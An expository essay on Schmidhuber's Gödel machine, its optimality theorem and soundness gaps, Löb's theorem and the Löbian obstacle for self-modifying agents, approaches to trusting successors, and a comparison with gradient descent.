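The theorem specifies a time step, *t*<sub>1</sub>, because checking and switching take time. When *check* finds a target theorem, it confirms that *t*<sub>1</sub> is still far enough in the future. It then sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. The machine has no other way to set the bit or start *switchprog*. Once running, *switchprog* can overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data.

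### What "globally optimal" means

Many search methods take any step that improves things, so they can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to show that a Gödel machine avoids this. The theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can formalise, and assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

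The proof compares the machine's two options at *t*<sub>1</sub>, to switch or to keep searching. Continuing the search includes the option of adopting any rewrite the searcher might find later. If one of those were worth waiting for, switching now would not be the better option, and the searcher could not have proved that it was. *The New AI*, another of Schmidhuber's papers, states that provably none of the alternatives still to come is worth waiting for. *2006*, Schmidhuber's (2006) overview of the history of AI, notes that this holds even for rewrites that destroy the proof searcher.

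This is a much weaker kind of optimality than the name suggests. Suppose some rewrite would multiply the machine's rewards by ten, but the searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find the proof. Since waiting would never produce this rewrite, it adds nothing to the right-hand side. The machine can therefore adopt a far worse rewrite that is still globally optimal in the theorem's sense, even though a machine that started with a different searcher might have found the better one in an hour. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, describing the optimality as relative to the initial searcher the designer chooses. It is also relative to the axioms and the utility function.

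The theorem applies only to rewrites the machine makes, so it also holds for a Gödel machine that searches for its whole lifetime without proving a single target theorem and so never rewrites itself.

Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine can then adopt a rewrite once it has proved that the change won't make things worse, even if it brings no gain. Under the revised optimality theorem, starting the rewrite is at least as good as waiting. The machine still can't make changes that waste time it could have spent earning rewards, because the left-hand side of the inequality accounts for the time the rewrite takes.

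### Consistency is not enough

The proof of the theorem relies on consistency to get from "the searcher has proved that switching is better" to "switching is better". But a consistent system can still prove a false target theorem, as long as it doesn't also prove the opposite.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour, looks for hidden fuel depots and earns rewards in proportion to how long it survives. Suppose its designer adds a false axiom that one depot never runs dry. The robot might then prove that it should delete its code for finding other depots, since exploring uses up fuel. The formal system is still consistent, but the rewrite leaves the robot without fuel once the depot runs out.

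The problem gets worse if the robot sees the empty depot, because *state2theorem* then adds this observation to a system whose axioms imply that the depot still has fuel. A contradiction implies every statement, so the searcher can now prove a target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that probabilities help to avoid such contradictions. If the axioms give the depot a 99.9% chance of having fuel, finding it empty doesn't contradict them. But the machine could still have deleted its exploration code based on a false figure.

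A false axiom about proofs can also be dangerous, even if it leaves the system consistent. For example, we can take a sound system that includes arithmetic and add the false axiom that the original system contains a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged system is still consistent, but it falsely proves that a search through the original system's proofs would eventually find a contradiction. Target theorems also depend on what searches will find, so they could be false in the same way.

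Consistency is enough in one case, when the machine's life is finite and its axioms correctly and completely describe a predictable world. The system could then, in principle, prove what happens at every step under both options. If a target theorem were false, the system could prove its negation, so a consistent system could not prove the theorem itself. But this assumes that the axioms about the world are correct, which is already part of soundness. In general, the optimality theorem requires that every target theorem the system proves is true. This is weaker than full soundness but stronger than the consistency that Schmidhuber assumes. The machine generally can't prove that this condition holds, because of Löb's theorem.

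### One proof for every level

A designer can put a meta-learner above a learner, and a further layer above that, but the top layer stays fixed.

Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine collapses all these levels into one. Suppose *switchprog* replaces part of the searcher. The new searcher will find different rewrites of the solver, and perhaps of itself, and these will affect what the machine finds later. All of this happens after *t*<sub>1</sub>, so it counts towards the left-hand side of the target theorem. A proof that the left-hand side is higher therefore takes account of every later rewrite that follows from this one. The machine doesn't need a separate test for improvements to its improver, because a new searcher counts as better only if it leads to more reward.

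Schmidhuber gives the same answer to readers who ask what stops a later rewrite from being destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, taking all its later effects into account. This correctly describes what the target theorem means, but it puts the whole difficulty into a single proof. The old searcher has to show that the new one is worth having, which requires reasoning about the long-run behaviour of a program that will itself act on proofs, in an environment about which both have incomplete information.

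The collapse of levels also doesn't guarantee recursive self-improvement, since a rewrite might change only the solver. In some environments, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever as fast as possible. Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine in such an environment may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It is still acting optimally under its utility function, but it can no longer improve itself.

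### A worked rewrite

Suppose a machine will run for 10<sup>12</sup> steps, and one subroutine of its proof searcher will use 10% of them, or 10<sup>11</sup>. Near the start of the run, the searcher finds a rewrite that takes 10<sup>6</sup> steps to carry out and halves the number of steps the subroutine needs. The rewrite saves 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps, or 49,999,000,000 after subtracting the steps used to carry it out, which is almost 5% of the machine's total.

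The machine only has to prove which option is better, without computing the utility of either. Those utilities depend on all its future rewards, which it may have no way of predicting. It can instead try to prove that the new subroutine gives the same answers in half the time, and that the steps this saves are worth more than the steps the rewrite uses. Schmidhuber also uses the example of a subroutine that becomes twice as fast, and suggests that such a proof may be easy.

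The proof doesn't require the machine's exact lifetime either. The rewrite saves 5% of all later steps, so after 20 million steps it has saved as many as it took. The machine only has to prove that it will run longer than that, and 20 million steps are 0.002% of its lifetime.

The machine does better to make this rewrite now than to wait for one that might make the subroutine ten times as fast. This rewrite leaves the rest of the searcher in place, so the machine can still find the better one, probably sooner than if it had waited. Every million steps of delay would also lose 50,000 steps of savings.

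The full proof is harder than this arithmetic suggests. A faster searcher reaches each result at a different time, when the inputs and the contents of memory may have changed, so it may find different rewrites from the old searcher. The machine has to prove that these differences won't lose more reward than the saved steps gain. If acting too early reduces reward, being faster could do harm unless the new program waits when necessary. Schmidhuber doesn't write out a proof for his example, so he hasn't shown that the proof is "easy", though that is a reasonable guess for simple environments.

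The target theorem also leaves out the time the machine has already spent searching. If the searcher had needed 90% of the machine's life to find this rewrite, 10<sup>11</sup> steps would remain, and the rewrite would save only 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> of them, not counting the steps needed to make it. That is a tenth of the earlier saving. The rewrite would still be globally optimal under the optimality theorem, because switching at that point is still better than waiting.

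Schmidhuber expects small rewrites like this one to be easier to justify than complete ones. In another of his examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent that has to avoid hunger doesn't have time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and decide the details later.

Larger changes are possible in principle. A machine that will run for 100 years might prove that it should spend the first 10 building itself faster hardware. If it earns no reward during those years, and would otherwise earn the same reward every year, the new hardware has to raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth, because it has only 90 years left to earn more than it would have earned in 100.

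### Improvements the machine cannot prove

In any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved. Schmidhuber concludes that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore improvements whose usefulness it can't prove. For some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem. It would then run its initial solver for its whole lifetime while spending time on a search that can't succeed.

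Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether the program ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have the property and others don't, no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that the program "print 7" outputs a 7. A Gödel machine only needs proofs for some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem covers infinite classes of programs, while a Gödel machine has a limited life and deals with a limited number of events. He is right about that, but neither his answer nor the theorem shows how many useful rewrites have proofs.

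Most real machines would run out of time or memory long before they reached these limits of logic. A machine that runs for ten years cannot use a proof that would take a century to find. Schmidhuber acknowledged in his 2006 overview that theoretically optimal methods did not yet lead to practical general problem solvers, because their initial overhead can be so large.

An electrical fault in the hardware can also flip a bit in the middle of a valid proof, so a real machine can't treat any theorem as certain. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version that works with statements of the form "this is true with probability p", and thinks it may be the most realistic approach.

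Schmidhuber is not troubled by unprovable improvements, because he thinks that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people aren't limited to proofs. Engineers often test a change and keep it without proving that it will always help. Schmidhuber's own earlier self-modifying systems also worked this way, undoing changes that the rewards didn't support. A Gödel machine that required a proof for every change would reject many improvements that a well-designed test would support. If its axioms were true, it would also avoid changes that pass a test by luck.

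Michael Zhang, a PhD student at Toronto, objects in his notes on the design that assuming a searcher able to work out expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would solve general AI, building one must be as hard as solving general AI, and that nearly all the difficulty is in the searcher. Schmidhuber does describe a specific initial searcher, which only has to compare utilities. But he doesn't show that it would find anything useful within a realistic lifetime, so the objection still applies to any machine people would want to use.

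### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber and Steunebrink worked on implementing the Gödel machine in the early 2010s. Steunebrink, who was then also collaborating with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, described their progress to Muehlhauser in 2013. He considered one of the main technical problems solved, namely how a program can inspect and change itself at any moment while running.

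His solution was a programming system called Sleight. It translates programs from the language Scheme into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. Programs running on Sleight can read and change the virtual machine's internal records, including the values of all variables and the list of tasks in progress. Since Sleight stores code in variables, a program can read and change its own code as it runs. A program can easily break itself this way, but Steunebrink said it can't crash the virtual machine.

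The timing of self-inspection matters too. A computer that adjusts its own settings at 2 a.m. every night has full access to itself, but it can't decide to inspect itself at noon. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances to inspect itself each second.

Some earlier systems gave programs access to their own interpreter, the program that runs them, by running that interpreter on another interpreter, and so on upwards. In theory, this "reflective tower" has no top. Steunebrink objected that the code's meaning would then have no foundation, because each interpreter depends on the one above. Sleight has one interpreter and keeps a stack of saved interpreter states. When a program needs to inspect the level above, Sleight takes a state off the stack and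 continues from there. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". A Gödel machine's hardware axioms therefore have to describe only one set of rules.

Those rules still had to be written as axioms. In 2013, Steunebrink was working on how to describe Sleight's behaviour inside a program that Sleight runs. He thought the rules were extremely simple, but warned of possible theoretical obstacles, including Löb's theorem. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the subject of a proof does not change during the proof. In a Gödel machine, the subject includes the theorem prover, which changes with every step of its reasoning and has to share limited time and memory with the solver.

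Steunebrink also distinguished between a system that changes itself directly and one that builds a modified copy. Direct changes are risky because the system may be unable to undo a change that disables the part it needs for repairs. But a flawed copy might be too powerful for anyone to stop. He was "not too optimistic" that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to become superintelligent. He expected that people would have to raise AI systems more like children, testing and correcting them as they grow, and he was also working on such a system.

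No one has built a full Gödel machine. Sleight gives a program the access to itself that the design requires, but it doesn't provide a searcher that can prove target theorems about a useful task. Some recent systems with "Gödel" in their names, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, change themselves without first requiring a proof.

### Introspective programs and language models

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a 2026 preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, connects the Gödel machine to language models. They argue that an AI can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation, an ability they call introspection. They compare it to a threshold that the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for machines that build other machines. A machine below the threshold produces only things simpler than itself, while one above it can produce something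 at least as complex.

Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene proved that for any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like the version of itself that the procedure produces. This makes it possible to write programs that work with their own source code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same.

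Zhang and colleagues claim that this introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, but only after two of its parts are replaced. They replace the evaluator, which could originally be anything that judges the simulation, with a proof checker that accepts a change only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose deadline has not passed. They also replace the part that makes modifications with Schmidhuber's proof searcher. Both systems get the same axioms and utility function. Zhang and colleagues then show that the two systems start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order and behave identically between rewrites.

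After these replacements, the result is not very surprising, because both systems search for the same proofs in the same order and act on them under the same condition, which Zhang and colleagues describe as equal by definition. The theorem shows that Kleene's method is another way to construct a Gödel machine. It doesn't extend Schmidhuber's guarantee to an introspective program that judges changes by test scores, or to a language model that criticises its own answers.

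Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also has the same gap as Schmidhuber's. They reuse the step in which consistency is supposed to make a proven comparison of utilities true, but that step requires soundness. Elsewhere they write that an introspective self-improver inevitably gives up global optimality and only approaches it as the simulation gets longer. Yet their equivalence holds for a simulation of any length, and their theorem counts every rewrite as globally optimal. These claims conflict unless they concern different evaluators or different meanings of "optimal".

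Zhang and colleagues conclude from published experiments that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves, and don't claim that these models meet the conditions. Some models can predict their own behaviour to a degree, but the studies disagree about whether they do it any better than another model could. There is also no established evidence that deployed models can read and change their own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in the text a model can process at once. An agent built around a model can rewrite the surrounding code, as the Gödel Agent does, but the model itself stays the same.

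## Why a system struggles to prove its successor trustworthy

A Gödel machine's proof searcher could rely on its replacement's proofs if it could show that everything their shared formal system proves is true. A theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove this about itself.

### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write Prov(*A*) for "*T* proves *A*". Löb's theorem is:

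If *T* proves Prov(*A*) → *A*, then *T* proves *A*.

The arrow means "if … then". So *T* can prove "if *A* has a proof in *T*, then *A* is true" only when it can prove *A* itself. For example, most mathematicians would accept that if the axioms of arithmetic prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), then the conjecture is true. But the axioms can't prove this "if … then" statement unless they also prove the conjecture.

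The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then *A*". Gödel's methods make such a sentence possible, much as a quine can contain its own code. The argument assumes that *T* proves Prov(*A*) → *A*, and then goes as follows:

1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *A*", because *S* is equivalent to that.
2. *T* also proves that it proves *S*, because checking a proof is mechanical and *T* can carry out the check.
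3. Putting these together, *T* proves *A*. So if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *A*.
4. By the assumption, if *T* proves *A*, then *A*. So if *T* proves *S*, then *A*.
5. *T* can go through steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *A*". That is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
6. *T* therefore also proves that it proves *S*. Together with the statement from step 5, this gives a proof of *A*.

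If *A* is the false statement 0 = 1, then Prov(*A*) → *A* means that *T* has no proof of 0 = 1, so *T* is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a consistent *T* can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent *T* also can't prove Prov(*A*) → *A* for every statement *A*, because it would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The argument relies on only a few properties of "proves", and many theories of rational agents assume the same properties for "knows" or "believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

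### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents approve further ones, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way of building such an agent runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. One of its components, the suggester, can propose another action, along with a proof in *T* that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise, so nobody has to trust the suggester.

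Suppose the suggester now proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor. The successor has the same design and also acts on proofs in *T*, but its suggester is better. To approve the replacement, the agent needs a proof of three things:

1. The replacement puts the successor in charge, so the result depends on what the successor does.
2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the agent's own.
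3. Whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's fallback.

The first two depend on the environment and the two fallbacks, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove them. For the third, the agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either take its fallback or take an action that *T* proves is at least as good. The first case is no problem. In the second, the agent must infer "this action is at least as good" from "*T* proves that this action is at least as good". This requires a statement of the form Prov(*A*) → *A* for every action the successor might take.

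By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove all of these statements only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback would then be the worst possible policy. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing and one possible action is to set fire to the laboratory. A sound *T* can't prove that setting the fire is at least as good as doing nothing, so the agent can't approve its successor by this argument.

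A better suggester is useful because it finds actions and proofs that the old one would have missed. The agent would lose this benefit if it avoided the problem by working out each action in advance and proving for itself that the action is good. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) describes the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the agent itself. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict exactly what a mind much smarter than their own will do. The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as how the successor chooses its actions.

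### Trusting too much

Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. One can write down a theory that extends ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the axiom that whatever this same theory proves is true, but by Löb's theorem that theory proves every statement.

Fallenstein and Soares also describe what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent fails because it trusts its later self too much. The agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step, it can press the button or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed even later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

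An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately, because it can't prove that its later self's reasoning is correct and so can't justify waiting. Here the obstacle prevents a mistake. Any solution has to let an agent approve good successors without letting it postpone acting forever.

Löb's theorem can sometimes help agents trust each other. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a chain of agents shares one formal system, and each agent decides whether to quit, continue the chain or "explode". If the agents search for proofs about their options in the right order, they can use Löb's theorem to prove that continuing is worthwhile. This fails if an agent has to consider exploding before it reaches the correct statement about continuing. The guarantee wouldn't be much use to an agent that keeps rewriting its proof search, since a rewrite could change the order.

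### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ZFC. Let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> plus the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> be *T*<sub>1</sub> plus the same kind of axiom about *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, because *T*<sub>7</sub> includes the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>6</sub> proves is true.

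That successor can approve one that uses *T*<sub>5</sub>. After seven rewrites the agent is down to *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't justify another rewrite this way. Starting with a higher theory only delays this. An agent that starts at *T*<sub>365</sub> and rewrites itself once a day reaches *T*<sub>0</sub> after a year. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though the process is supposed to produce better reasoners.

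To avoid running out of theories, Fallenstein and Soares use an endless sequence of sound theories, which Fallenstein had found earlier, to design an agent that can justify rewrites indefinitely. Each theory can prove that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for statements of the form "at every time *t*, this property holds", where a computer could check the property. One such property is "up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world". "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, so this guarantee doesn't directly support the reasoning in the procrastination paradox. To make the method work, the agent compares total rewards over time, and rewards in the distant future count for very little. Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach more promising than the descending chain, but still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

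### Licences to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that may take some action once it has verified a statement *A*. To save time, it builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same formal system. When the assistant reports that it has found a proof of *A*, the machine knows that *A* has a proof but can't conclude that *A* is true. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows that the check will succeed.

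Letting the machine act if it learns either that *A* is true or that *A* has a proof works for the assistant, but not in general. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* has a proof" without being able to tell which. It then can't act, even though knowing either one would allow it to. It might also prove that its system can prove some property for each number *n* separately, yet be unable to prove that the property holds for all numbers.

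Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", which means roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The machine can always infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. The logic also drops the assumption that statements involving assertibility must be either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. Weaver then allows the machine to act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it could have acted on *A*. This handles the assistant and both of the harder cases.

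The method is safe only if the original system is sound. Weaver shows that consistency is not enough by taking arithmetic and adding the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent, but once he adds assertibility, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other statement is then assertible too, so the machine may take any action.

Weaver considers delegating actions much harder. A machine with an assistant only has to accept one result at a time, while a machine that hands over control has to approve in advance every decision its successor might make. He suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or, for a machine that modifies itself, limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also constructs an endless chain of agents that use the same system, each held to a slightly stricter standard of proof than the one before. Weaver measures the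 standards with a sequence of numbers that goes down by 1 at every step and never ends. No ordinary whole numbers do that, so the numbers have no definite values. He calls the method "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem in its current form has a standard solution.

Researchers have done little practical testing. In Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews*, an outside reviewer assessed a prototype that automatically proves reflection principles, which are statements that connect what a system proves to what is true. The reviewer noted that self-updating programs motivated the work, but that the prototype had apparently not been tested on one.

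### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that can't be certain its successor is trustworthy might still be confident that it is. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, as long as it knows them only approximately. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, it can be certain that the probability is in that range, but it can't always be certain of the exact value.

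This is enough to deal with sentences such as "the system gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the probability were 0.4, the system would be certain that it was below 0.5 and therefore that the sentence is true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it were 0.6, the system would be certain that the sentence is false, so the probability would have to be 0. That leaves 0.5, which the system can settle on because it can't tell whether the value is exactly 0.5 or very slightly less.

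This approach gives a system a consistent way to describe its own beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem of trusting successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm comes to give a probability close to 1 to statements such as "*T* has no contradiction whose proof is under a million symbols long", although it can't prove that *T* is consistent in general. It also learns to treat its own future probabilities as roughly reliable. But the algorithm is far too slow to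 use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also concern what a system believes, while an agent choosing a successor needs to know how the successor will act as well.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It drops the requirement of proof and defines trust by preference: an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A property of the agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change that property over time.

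Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent that could modify itself before the toss would therefore want to change how it makes decisions.

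Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation. Any plan that includes self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some plan that doesn't, so if rewards depend only on behaviour, the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. The proof is short because the hard problem, trusting a later self whose decisions the agent can't predict, doesn't arise when the agent has already worked out everything it will do.

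In the other version, the agent makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing if the choices differ. If it assigns an 80% chance to its other choice being red, choosing red is worth $4 on average and choosing green $2. It may therefore choose red twice, and would do better if it modified itself to choose green.

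Demski and colleagues can prove that this version tiles if they assume that such problems don't arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good. They then try narrower assumptions, one of which is roughly that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as any choice it could commit to now. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if this expectation is slightly off. If the agent misjudges its later choice by 0.1 units of utility, modifying itself can look better by up to 0.1, so the error doesn't grow. The follow-up doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks as the agent learns, which would have to happen for every possible modification.

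These results concern agents that have no reason to change themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this case from the harder one, in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor and needs it to remain trustworthy and helpful. An agent that never wants to modify itself keeps its good properties but doesn't improve itself.

### Does the obstacle stop a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that if a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it can't prove in general that the new machine's decisions will be good, because it can't prove that those axioms are consistent.

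The target theorem causes a second problem because it compares switching with continuing to search. The machine can't rule out that its axioms contradict each other. If they do, the searcher could find a proof in favour of any rewrite, and by luck it might adopt the best possible program. The machine therefore can't prove that waiting is worth less than the best possible outcome, which makes it very hard to prove that switching now is strictly better.

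Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the machine could ever find a proof that covers all its later rewrites. Schmidhuber had argued years earlier that the first proof already covers them, but his argument doesn't settle their criticism.

This obstacle doesn't block every rewrite. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine's initial program spends a long time on preparations that earn nothing. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and can earn at most 1 point per step. Switching to a lever-pressing program takes one step, so it earns 999 points. If finding any other rewrite would take at least ten steps, waiting can earn at most 990, whatever program the machine later adopts and whether or not its axioms are consistent. The machine can therefore prove that switching now is better without assuming that any future proof is correct. But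 the new program only presses the lever, so it will never improve itself again.

The machine can't rule out harm even from what looks like the safest kind of change, a rewrite that gives the same results in less time, such as Schmidhuber's faster subroutine in the proof searcher. Faster search is an advantage only if what it finds is good. If the axioms are contradictory, a faster searcher may reach a disastrous rewrite sooner.

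Speeding up the solver is easier to justify. Suppose the machine proves that a new routine in the solver gives the same answers sooner, and it keeps the searcher on the same timetable. If getting the answers sooner doesn't change anything the searcher reads, the machine will make the same later rewrites at the same steps with or without the new routine. Because those rewrites appear on both sides of the target theorem, the machine doesn't have to prove that they are good. It only has to prove that getting answers sooner earns more reward in the meantime and doesn't reduce reward later.

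In most real environments, acting sooner changes what happens next, so few rewrites would meet these conditions exactly. Those that do leave the searcher unchanged, so they don't amount to recursive self-improvement. The system most needs the trust it lacks when a rewrite would make the searcher better at finding new rewrites.

Some people doubt that there is an obstacle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Löb's theorem only prevents an agent from establishing in advance, by logic alone, that its reasoning is sound. People can't do that either, and they use formal reasoning every day. The point is fair for agents in general, which can have good evidence that a method of reasoning works without a proof. But a Gödel machine can't rewrite itself based on such evidence unless it can use its axioms to turn that evidence into a proof.

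## Self-modification by gradient descent

Gradient descent changes a network without a proof that the particular change is good. It only needs the slope of the loss at the current weights. Write *w* for the list of weights, *L*(*w*) for the loss, ∇*L*(*w*) for its gradient and η for the step size. Each step is then

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − η∇*L*(*w*<sub>old</sub>).

The descent lemma gives a condition under which a gradient descent step must lower the loss. This guarantee is far weaker than a target theorem but far easier to get.

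### The descent lemma

A step can fail by being too long, as when the toy network in the background section overshot the right answer. The safe length depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance of 1 changes the gradient by at most *K*, moving them by 0.1 changes it by at most *K*/10, and so on. Then for any change *d* to the weights,

*L*(*w* + *d*) ≤ *L*(*w*) + ∇*L*(*w*)·*d* + (*K*/2)‖*d*‖².

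The middle term is the change we would get if the slope stayed the same all the way. The last term, in which ‖*d*‖ is the length of the step, is the most that a changing slope can add. Gradient descent uses *d* = −η∇*L*(*w*), which gives

*L*(*w*<sub>new</sub>) ≤ *L*(*w*<sub>old</sub>) − η(1 − η*K*/2)‖∇*L*(*w*<sub>old</sub>)‖².

If η is below 2/*K*, the bracket is positive, so the loss must fall unless the gradient is already zero.

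This one proof covers every step that meets the condition, whereas a Gödel machine has to find a new proof for each rewrite. But nobody knows a useful value of *K* for a large network, so engineers find a workable step size by trial. They also usually calculate the gradient from a small batch of examples, and a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on the rest of the data.

Even when the condition holds, the lemma covers only the measured loss, which may differ from what people want. If a spam filter's loss counts its errors on last year's mail, every step can lower the loss while the filter gets worse at catching this year's spam. The lemma also compares the new weights only with the old ones, not with better weights farther away. Unlike a target theorem, it doesn't cover later changes, so a step can lower the loss and still leave the weights where little further progress is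 possible.

### One weight, two valleys

Suppose a network has a single weight *x* and the loss

*f*(*x*) = *x*⁴ − 2*x*² + 0.3*x*.

The slope is 4*x*³ − 4*x* + 0.3. Starting from 1.5 with a step size of 0.05, gradient descent goes as follows:

| Step | *x* | Slope | *f*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 7.80 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.33 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.67 | −0.68 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 0.38 | −0.70 |
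| 10 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.71 |

The first step moves *x* by 0.05 × 7.8 = 0.39. Between −1.5 and 1.5, the slope never changes faster than 23 per unit of *x*, so *K* is 23 and a step size below 2/23, or about 0.087, is safe. By the lemma, the first step must lower the loss by at least 1.29, and the actual decrease is 1.63.

The steps then shrink as the curve flattens, and *x* settles near 0.96. But the lowest point of the curve is near −1.04, where *f* is about −1.31. To get there, *x* would have to cross a hump near 0.08, where *f* is just above zero. Every small step from 0.96 towards the hump raises the loss, so gradient descent never takes one.

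A proof can justify the whole jump. Replacing *x* with −*x* leaves *x*⁴ and *x*² unchanged and reverses the sign of the last term, so

*f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*) − 0.6*x*.

For any positive *x*, flipping the sign therefore lowers the loss. At *x* = 0.96, the flip lowers it by about 0.58, and a few more gradient steps reach the bottom of the deeper valley. A Gödel machine with the goal of making *f* small could prove from the formula that the flip lowers the loss, without trying any negative numbers.

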